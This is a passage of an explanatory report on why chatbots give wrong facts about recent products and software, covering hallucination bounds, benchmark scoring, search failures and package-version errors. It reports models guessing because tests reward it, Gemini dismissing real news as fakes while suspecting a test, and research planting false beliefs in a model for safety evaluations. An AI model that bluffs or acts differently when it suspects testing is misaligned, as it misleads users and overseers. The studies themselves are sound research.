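- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| the number that are errors.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often statements above the 1/|E| threshold occur in the model's own output and in the training text, and takes the difference.

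The proof has two cases, one for each way to label a statement wrongly. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the probability that it writes one of them. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all rejected valid statements together make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. If they make up more than |V|/|E| of the training text, the missing probability has gone to errors below the threshold, or the model is miscalibrated. The factor of two arises because each kind of mistake counts for half of the test.

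A model that mislabels 10 percent of the statements will therefore write falsehoods about 20 percent of the time, minus the two corrections. For birthdays missing from the training data, no program can do better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound is close to 100 percent. The first correction is tiny here because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

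The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. A large δ would mean that training had not finished, because scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down together would still improve the base model's predictions. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after post-training. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would have a large δ because its output would look nothing like the training text.

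A second version of the bound covers answers to questions. It depends on the largest number of valid answers to any question and the smallest number of errors, so it is weak when a question has few plausible wrong answers. It sets no minimum error rate for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phone exists. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option. With two options, a model's error rate is at least the lowest mislabelling rate that any model of the same design could achieve.

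### A specification that appears once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts and assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, and the current limit of an electrical connector (how many amps each contact can safely carry) fits it roughly. The supply voltage of a popular circuit board may appear in thousands of forum posts, while the current limit of an obscure connector may appear only in its data sheet.

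For such facts the bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

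The singleton rate matters because the share of things that appear once in a large sample is a good guide to how often the next thing will be one the sample missed, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many connectors appear once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all, and the guaranteed errors are about those missing connectors rather than the ones mentioned once. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is barely above the bound, so an ideal learner could get the once-mentioned connectors right, though a real model may forget some of them.

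The corrections make the bound much weaker for connectors than for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and 100 million training examples, the term with N lowers the bound by about 1.5 percentage points. For birthdays, the term for wrong answers lowers it by another half a point, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18 percent before subtracting δ. If a connector has only 20 plausible current ratings, 19 of them wrong, that term is 10.5 points and the minimum falls to 8 percent.

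Current limits are not fully arbitrary, since connectors of similar size and construction often have similar limits. This helps a model guess correctly, but it also makes wrong guesses harder to spot, because the wrong figure would suit a similar connector.

The theorem assumes that users ask about the same mix of things as the training text covers, so it does not apply to new products. Kalai and colleagues list a changed mix as a separate source of error, along with false statements in the training data. The training data contains none of the final specifications of a phone launched after the cutoff, whatever the singleton rate. The theorem also assumes clean data, so it leaves out errors caused by outdated pages, such as those with the old price of the Deutschlandticket.

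### The scoring example

Customers use post-trained models rather than base models, and post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues explain why models still guess by comparing tests of language models to school exams. A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should never leave a blank, and most language model tests are scored the same way, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

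Suppose a model gives its answer for a current limit a 60 percent chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right would beat abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The same guess would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model would do better to abstain.

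Under the formula, a guess scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The table gives the average score of a guess; abstaining always scores 0.

| Confidence in the guess | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
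| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Saying that a product doesn't exist can also be a guess. In the earlier illustration with ordinary shoppers, a product name that the model did not recognise shortly before its cutoff had a 28 percent chance of being real. If a test asks whether the product exists and does not deduct points for wrong answers, "no" earns 0.72 points on average, "yes" earns 0.28, and "I have no record of it" earns nothing. Training on such a test would teach the model to answer "no". With the 75 percent threshold, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, "no" would earn an average of 0.72 − 0.28 × 3 = −0.12, slightly worse than admitting ignorance.

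In the same illustration, the chance that an unrecognised name is real rises to 88 percent a year or more after the cutoff. Denying that the name is real would then earn 0.12 points on average without a penalty and about −2.5 with one, but the model would still tend to deny it.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code passes tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer with false details. Several of the ten also used a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

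This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly companies respond to it, because they also train on people's ratings and on tests they do not publish. Measuring that requires looking at how much models actually guess.

### How often recent models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues tested models on specialised factual questions. Models gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and scored zero for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues, that scoring without penalties encourages models and their developers to attempt every question.

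The benchmark's first version had 6,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 on 42 topics, and models answer them without tools such as web search. The company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

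The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55 percent. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent at maximum effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent at high effort.

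About 17 percent of Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, though a reader could easily take the 50 percent figure to mean that half were. The 17 percent follows from the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis gives net scores of 54 for Carbon, 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, and an accuracy of 68 percent for Fable 5.1. The other figures below are calculated from these and the hallucination rates, and rounded.

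| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. Carbon got fewer questions right but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. Someone who will check every answer may prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for someone about to order a connector based on one reply.

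Other published hallucination rates use other measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent on its launch page, then changed it to 2 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 percent for the same model on the first version of its benchmark. Figures this far apart can't describe the same thing, so a buyer would learn very little by comparing one company's figure with another's.

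The benchmark covers business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined area of science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis also compares models within each area and, for software engineering, within each programming language. It colours the net scores from worst to best within each subject, so a green cell for software means that a model scored well compared with other models. The colours do not show whether models guess less about software than about law. None of the six areas is specifically about consumer products, and questions about a phone or a circuit board could produce quite different rates.

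### Is guessing avoidable?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that chatbots would always hallucinate, and articles in *Scientific American* and *Nature* made the same argument. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor chatbot, so it shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle but not that a useful model can avoid it.

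The benchmark results are better evidence. Gemini 4 Carbon was the top model on Artificial Analysis' overall index when it came out, and it guessed on only 11 percent of the questions it missed. Rates have also changed sharply between models from the same company. Gemini 3 Pro, covered in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, led the benchmark in late 2025 because it knew so much. It answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 39 percent for Grok 4, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was only 13, so it must have answered about 40 percent wrongly. The next version cut the hallucination rate by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

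The guessing rate of OpenAI's models also fell on the first version of the benchmark, from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis found only a modest gain in accuracy. If models guessed only because they lacked knowledge, such a small gain should not have nearly halved the rate.

A model's overall strength also doesn't explain the differences in hallucination rate. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39 percent accuracy, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than the leading models but had a low hallucination rate. In late 2026, Command A+ had the third-lowest rate, 14 percent, but was not near the top for accuracy. Most of the guessing by current models therefore looks like a result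 of how developers train them. Developers need not have intended this, since training for high scores on right-or-wrong tests would produce a model that guesses.

However, lowering the rate can also reduce the range of valid answers a model gives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A chatbot that abstains does the latter. Gemini 4 Argon, with its rate of 4 percent, did not have one of the three best net scores, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It declined or only partly answered most of the others.

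These figures don't show how many of the declined questions Argon could have answered. It probably knew the answers to some of them, as GPT-5 did on the financial questions. A fair test of how many correct answers are lost to abstention would train the same model with and without penalties for wrong answers, then compare what each version got right. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close, and accuracy rose slightly, but the two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess.

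The drawback is also smaller when a chatbot can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems with external tools, because they are better at recognising which questions to pass to those tools. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that their scoring argument applies equally to models that can search. When a search finds no clear answer, right-or-wrong grading still scores a guess higher than an admission that the search failed.

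Their theory also leaves out some of the errors that matter most for products. In their example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition does not count this as an error, because the answer may be true and nothing in the question shows that the person meant landlines. The same problem arises when a customer asks about an Nvidia model number shared by a desktop card and a laptop chip. A penalty for wrong answers would not teach a model to ask which one the customer has unless the test also gave credit for asking.

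### What has changed in the tests

Kalai and colleagues asked for stated confidence thresholds in the main tests rather than more hallucination benchmarks, which they expected to make little difference while the large majority of tests still rewarded guesses. They would write the threshold into each question, because whether a guess is sensible depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A single well-calibrated model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty is hidden, the scoring rule determines whether a cautious or a bold model does better.

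They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies too much to standardise. A wrong current limit can melt a connector, while a wrong launch date for a phone is usually harmless. A stated threshold is a rough substitute, but everyone can see it. Several exams have done something similar, including older versions of the American SAT.

Since then, the most visible change has been in Artificial Analysis' own Intelligence Index, a combined score that companies and journalists often cite. The index no longer includes MMLU-Pro but does include AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index, and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5 percent. That 5 percent is enough to change the best strategy. Suppose a model is certain of 60 out of 100 answers and has a guess for each of the other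 40, with a 60 percent chance of being right. If it guesses every time, it gets 84 right and earns 8.4 index points for accuracy. It earns none for avoiding hallucinations, because it answers every question it doesn't get right incorrectly instead of abstaining, which makes its hallucination rate 100 percent. If it abstains on all 40, it earns 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding hallucinations, or 11 in total.

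But the index also gives 10 percent of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions graded as right or wrong. On the same mix of questions, guessing would earn 8.4 points there and abstaining only 6. Over both tests, the two models nearly tie, with 16.8 points for the one that always guesses and 17 for the one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues predicted this problem, although the new scoring does stop guessing from winning. The new scoring already affects the rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

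A stricter penalty would change the order of the leading models much more. With 3 points off for each wrong answer, as under a 75 percent threshold, the results in the table above would give Carbon about 45, Opus 5.5 about 13 and Fable 5.1 about 2, the reverse of their order by accuracy alone. Fable 5.1 might well score higher if the instructions announced the penalty, since it could then abstain more.

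Some newer tests penalise false statements in other ways. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a maker of AI tools for lawyers, and gives no credit for a task if the finished document contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. That test is not part of the index. None of the nine tests in the index uses the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. HLE-Diamond comes closest, because the model is told to give a confidence score with each answer, but a wrong answer given with full confidence is still penalised no more heavily than one given with doubt.

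## Why web search does not always correct the error

Artificial Analysis measures hallucination rates without web access, but most big chatbots can search the web, which helps a great deal with recent facts. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), Claude scored 0.01 out of 1 without tools on questions about GDP after its training cutoff, and 0.68 with search.

Microsoft's Copilot often gave outdated answers in Search Engine World's test even though it visibly ran searches. To correct an error in its memory, a chatbot has to run a search, word the query well, find a page about the right product, rely on that page rather than its memory where the two conflict, and put the right fact into the answer.

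*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended, such as who currently runs a company. In its current figures, from runs in August 2026, GPT-5 got 71 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 66 percent. Every answer given without a search was wrong. GPT-5 skipped the search on 8 percent of the questions and got another 21 percent wrong after searching, so most of its errors came on questions where it had searched.

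### Deciding to search

Kale's questions used phrases like "currently" and "as of now", which may make a search more likely. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the general-knowledge questions.

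GPT-5 mini and Grok searched the web 98 or 99 percent of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent". Without such a cue, the rate fell to 82 percent for GPT-5 mini and 77 percent for Grok. Pathirage and Srijomkwan made this comparison after seeing the results, using a crude word match, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The lower rate is still a problem for product questions, which often contain no cue. For example, "How much power does this router use?" doesn't indicate whether the router came out ten years ago or last month.

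Mistral Small searched on only 20 percent of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to the right answer. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", even though a search would probably have found the answer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more readily.

### Wording the query

The model writes the search query, so the query can contain the same outdated assumption as an answer from memory. A model that treats the iPhone 15 as Apple's newest phone may search for iPhone 15 reviews and find accurate pages about the wrong phone. Kale had annotators review failed searches and assign each a single cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they blamed the query in 44 percent of cases, source quality in 40 percent and the use of the evidence in 16 percent. Two smaller models had similar results. The percentages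 for GPT-5 add up to 107, so at least one must be wrong.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) studied legal questions whose right answer can depend on which law was in force on a given date. The search agents (models that plan and run their own searches) tended to favour the period around their training cutoff. Agents without special training wrote between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a time, while one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, wrote more than 500. All the agents used the same underlying model and system prompt, so the difference came from the training.

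A wrong first guess can also affect every later query. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes put information from memory into their queries. When a guess did not fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and go back to the question, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same guess. A model that kept searching this way after misreading a part number would collect more pages about the wrong part.

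Searching again often doesn't help. In Kale's test, GPT-5 was right 81 percent of the time when it searched once and 69 percent when it searched twice. Models probably search twice mainly on harder questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that the second search did harm.

### Finding the page for the exact product

Search can also return a page that is too new. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that models with web search did better on recent law than on older law, apparently because the search tended to return the current version of a statute, though the study calls its evidence for this bias mixed. The owner of an old circuit board could have the same problem if the maker's site highlights the latest revision. Programmers can partly avoid it with tools that supply the documentation for a chosen version.

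Even when a search returns the right page, the model may not open it. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) found that models searched more often than they opened pages, which suggests that they often rely on the short extracts in the search results. An extract from a data sheet can easily include a current limit but omit the column heading that identifies the variant.

The search tool also makes a large difference, and one poorly matched to the model can produce worse results than no search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 got 49 percent right without search and 70 percent with OpenAI's own search, but only 41 percent with a commercial tool called Tavily and 36 percent with DuckDuckGo.

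Kale also tried a simple program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71 to 91 percent, and the other three models improved by at least 19 points. This suggests that the models missed many correct answers because of their own choices about searching. But Kale had picked questions whose answers appear in the first one or two results, which suits the program. It would probably do worse on questions about an obscure connector.

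### When the page contradicts memory

Hu and colleagues disagree with Kale about where most failures occur. They checked whether each failed search had found the necessary pages, then reran the model with only those pages. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results back in. If the answer was then wrong, they attributed the error to the extra pages. Of the failures they reviewed, 89 percent for GPT-5.4 and all of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a mistake in using the evidence. Only about a quarter involved the query or the search results.

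Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Kale asked for single facts, while Hu and colleagues chose questions that take several steps and turn up conflicting pages. Hu and colleagues also allowed a failure to have more than one cause. Kale's results are probably the better guide for a question about one phone's price, and Hu and colleagues' results are probably better for a comparison of several phones.

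A page can also conflict with the model's memory. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports that models relied too much on memory in some studies and followed the supplied text in others. In one study, models readily accepted a text that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence, but favoured their memory when they were also given text that supported it.

*Task Matters* (2025) reports that a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the supplied text. This could easily happen with new products. A search for a newly released phone may return reviews alongside last year's rumours, which match what the model learned in training.

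Whether a model accepts what it retrieves also depends on how well it already knows the subject. Researchers can measure this by comparing the scores a model gives to possible answers with and without the retrieved pages. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the supplied text when their confidence is low. A chatbot should therefore accept a data sheet for an obscure connector more readily than a page that contradicts thousands of articles about the iPhone. Much of this research used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is more useful for understanding the kind of error than for estimating how often current models make it.

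### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. According to BusinessGhana, its training data included nothing after 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images.

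Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised.

Some doubt about the articles was reasonable, since users can paste in anything and a model without search can't check it. But Gemini called real articles fake when it could have said that it was unable to verify the date. Chatbots make the same mistake about phones when they conclude that a phone doesn't exist because they have no record of it. Karpathy suspected that his early version of Gemini had an outdated system prompt, which may have contributed to the error.

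Google's previous model had made a similar mistake. In an April 2025 forum post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quoted the model's reasoning (the text it writes before its final answer), which attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it was, Gemini apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

Even with search turned on, a model can treat accurate results as false. In February 2026, a user who worked with several AI models published parts of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it treated the 2026 dates in the search results as warning signs and suggested "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked it to name the leading language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 "future" models in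 its reasoning and dismissed the search results about them as fictional. Both models were real, and the user was already using GPT-5.2 at work.

The user found the final answers nearly always reasonable and complained mainly about the wasted time. Another user had asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about AI in November. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future, but its reply contained only ordinary edits. People who see only the answers may therefore underestimate how often a model doubts recent facts. The doubt did little harm in these cases but might have done more if the user had asked for fact-checking.

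### Why Gemini doubted its search results

Of the explanations users proposed, the one with the most direct evidence is that Gemini suspected a test. This suspicion appears repeatedly in its published reasoning, and in one case Gemini treated the current date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The reasoning shows that the suspicion occurred, but not that it caused the doubt. A model that already believes it is 2024 may suggest a test to explain the dates it sees.

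The user with the newsletter speculated that Google had used too much reinforcement learning on test-like tasks, and that the model therefore came to treat anything unusual as a test. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. Google could check this by comparing versions of the model from different stages of training.

A third user wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of a chatbot. Such training might make a model less likely to accept any strange web page. Nobody offered evidence for this, and it doesn't fit Karpathy's case well, because Gemini rejected what he gave it directly but accepted what it found on the web. Training against injection should make a model more wary of web pages than of material the user provides.

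The initial mistake about the year follows from old training data and needs none of these explanations. The Stanford study suggests that putting the date in the prompt may not fully correct the mistake.

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced similar language in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test. It abstained 79 times after apparently searching, and 31 of its stated reasons mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. But the researchers suspect that their software failed to pass the search results to the final step, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's models had the same problem.

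### Facts supplied in the prompt

An operator can state a recent fact in the prompt instead of relying on search. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested whether a model can learn to treat such a fact as its own knowledge. They used false facts because they wanted to build safety tests in which a model believes something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it.

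The researchers had a Claude model write about 10,000 false facts. For each fact they used, another Claude model wrote several hundred news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these documents, with the relevant fact in a labelled field before each one. After training, they put new false facts in the field and asked the model questions that depended on them. The belief rate is the share of replies that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

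On simple questions, the belief rate was 9 percent before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also had a user object twice to the false fact. The original model still asserted it at the end of 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for a trained version. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the latter rate to 55 percent.

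Facts dated after the training cutoff were an exception. Even the trained models tended to attribute these to the prompt, because they had no prior knowledge of the events. They would likewise have no prior knowledge of a new phone. This is not much of a problem for a shop's chatbot, because "according to the information I have, the phone went on sale in August" is a good answer, and it lets the customer see where the claim comes from.

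The facts in the test were false, so the original model was right to give them up, and its 0.6 percent is less worrying than it looks. It would matter more if the chatbot abandoned a true fact when a customer objected. The study does not show whether a model would hold on to a true but surprising fact any better.

Training a model to believe its prompt also has drawbacks. On average, the trained model rated invented things, such as a made-up mineral, as 11.6 percent likely to be real, up from 0.8 percent. It would also believe any mistake the operator made. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed chatbots.

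### The risk of accepting any page

A chatbot that accepted every search result would avoid Gemini's problem but repeat any errors it found. Hu and colleagues measured this by giving models fixed sets of pages that always included the right ones. They added outdated pages, then pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. The hardest sets also contained old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts.

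| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and invented pages as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

The models handled outdated pages fairly well when the dates were accurate. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7 points. It fell by 24 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and unreliable pages. The models evidently relied heavily on dates and addresses, so a shop that updates the date on a page but not the price could unintentionally mislead a chatbot.

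Having GPT-5.4 mini assess each page before answering raised its accuracy on the fourth set from 43 to 58 percent. On the third set, which had no deliberately false pages, the same step lowered accuracy slightly, from 56 to 53 percent. Assessing pages helps when some are false, but it can also lead a model to reject good ones.

Search poses a different problem when the product does not exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved answers to answerable questions but made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones, including those with a false premise. Models declined much more reliably when the search results contained evidence against the premise. A search for an imaginary processor, however, is more likely to return pages about similar real ones, as Bing's did for the 9950X3D.

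### How search changes the answer

A search can also spoil an answer that would have been right. Kale tested this with 783 questions about older facts, which the models could have answered from memory. Where GPT-5 mini searched, the search helped overall. It corrected 246 of the model's 363 wrong answers but spoiled 26 of the 244 right ones.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found, in a small test of numerical estimates on subjects such as health and personality, that web search increased the typical error by 140 percent for Claude Sonnet and 77 percent for Gemini Pro. Search should help more with specifications, because each has one correct, published value.

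The models' stated confidence also became less reliable. Kale asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With search, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident, but this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 mini got 85 percent of the answers right with search, so even complete confidence in every answer would have produced a gap of only 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The actual gap was larger, so some of its correct answers must have had low confidence scores. A model's confidence score after a search is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

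### What developers put in the system prompt

Developers try to prevent some of these errors with instructions. For example, Anthropic told Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and Cursor told the model its name. But models do not always accept the information in their prompts. When the user asked Gemini 3 for help with the newsletter, the prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model treated the date as part of the fiction.

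Some evidence suggests that dates in prompts help. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at cases where four open models gave an outdated answer even though the study had already shown that they could produce the newer one. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. The figures therefore don't apply to phones missing from the training data, though a date might at least prompt the model to search for those.

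No one seems to have published a test comparing a chatbot with and without a notice like Anthropic's on questions about new products. One of the users who discussed Gemini's doubts suggested instead training models to expect surprising search results, but that also seems to be untested.

Some instructions may make the problem worse. Pathirage and Srijomkwan told most of their models to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. Mistral Small received this instruction and rarely searched. GPT-5 mini did not receive it, because of a programming mistake, and searched far more. The instruction is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Grok 4 Fast also received it and searched as often as GPT-5 mini. But an operator who uses a similar instruction to save money could be discouraging the searches that product questions need, and would have to run the same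 questions without it to find out.

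## Effects on programming: versions, packages and code review

A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer about a phone before anything happens, but in programming, other software often acts on the answer. Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. A project lists its libraries, usually with version numbers, in a file called a manifest. A package manager reads the manifest and downloads each library from a registry, a public catalogue of software packages. JavaScript programmers mostly use the npm registry, Python programmers use PyPI and Java programmers use Maven Central.

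A package manager needs the exact name and version. If one character is wrong, it either finds nothing or installs something else. Many libraries release new versions every few weeks, so a model's information about them goes out of date much faster than its information about phones. But except for packages that a company keeps private, a program can usually find out whether a package or version exists by querying a registry, which is almost instant. There is therefore little excuse for a coding tool that wrongly says one doesn't exist.

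### Version numbers from memory

Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing dependencies, tested how well a model does without a registry. For Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, it gave GPT-5 the names and current versions of 36,870 packages used in business software and asked which version to upgrade to. In 27.76 percent of cases, GPT-5 recommended a version that did not exist. It also stated its confidence each time:

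| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Nonexistent versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.4% |

In Sonatype's own table, only 23 of the 10,235 versions that GPT-5 invented came with high confidence, which seems to contradict the company's warning that the model makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence". GPT-5's stated confidence was therefore a fairly good guide to when it was guessing, but a program that reads only the version number discards it.

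The follow-up, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models on about 37,000 packages: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. Williams (2026) covered it in March in *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades*. The older models invented about one version in four, and the best of the newer ones about one in sixteen. Over the same period, the share of answers recommending the current version be kept rose from about 17 to 33 percent.

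Sonatype does not count "no change" as a hallucination, so a model that always gave this answer would have a hallucination rate of zero. Part of the improvement therefore comes from caution rather than better knowledge. Sonatype presents this caution as a hidden danger because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious known vulnerabilities (published security flaws) in place. But 93 to 95 percent of the "no change" answers were about versions with no known vulnerabilities, so keeping them did no immediate harm.

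Both reports recommend Sonatype's own product, which comes out ahead on security scores that the company devised. The counts of nonexistent versions are more trustworthy because anyone with the list of recommendations could check them against the public registries.

### Functions that change between versions

A model can identify the right version of a library and still write code for a different one. Maintainers sometimes rename a library's functions or change the inputs they accept. They usually mark the old function as deprecated first, meaning it still works but will be removed in a later version. In June 2021, for example, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq.

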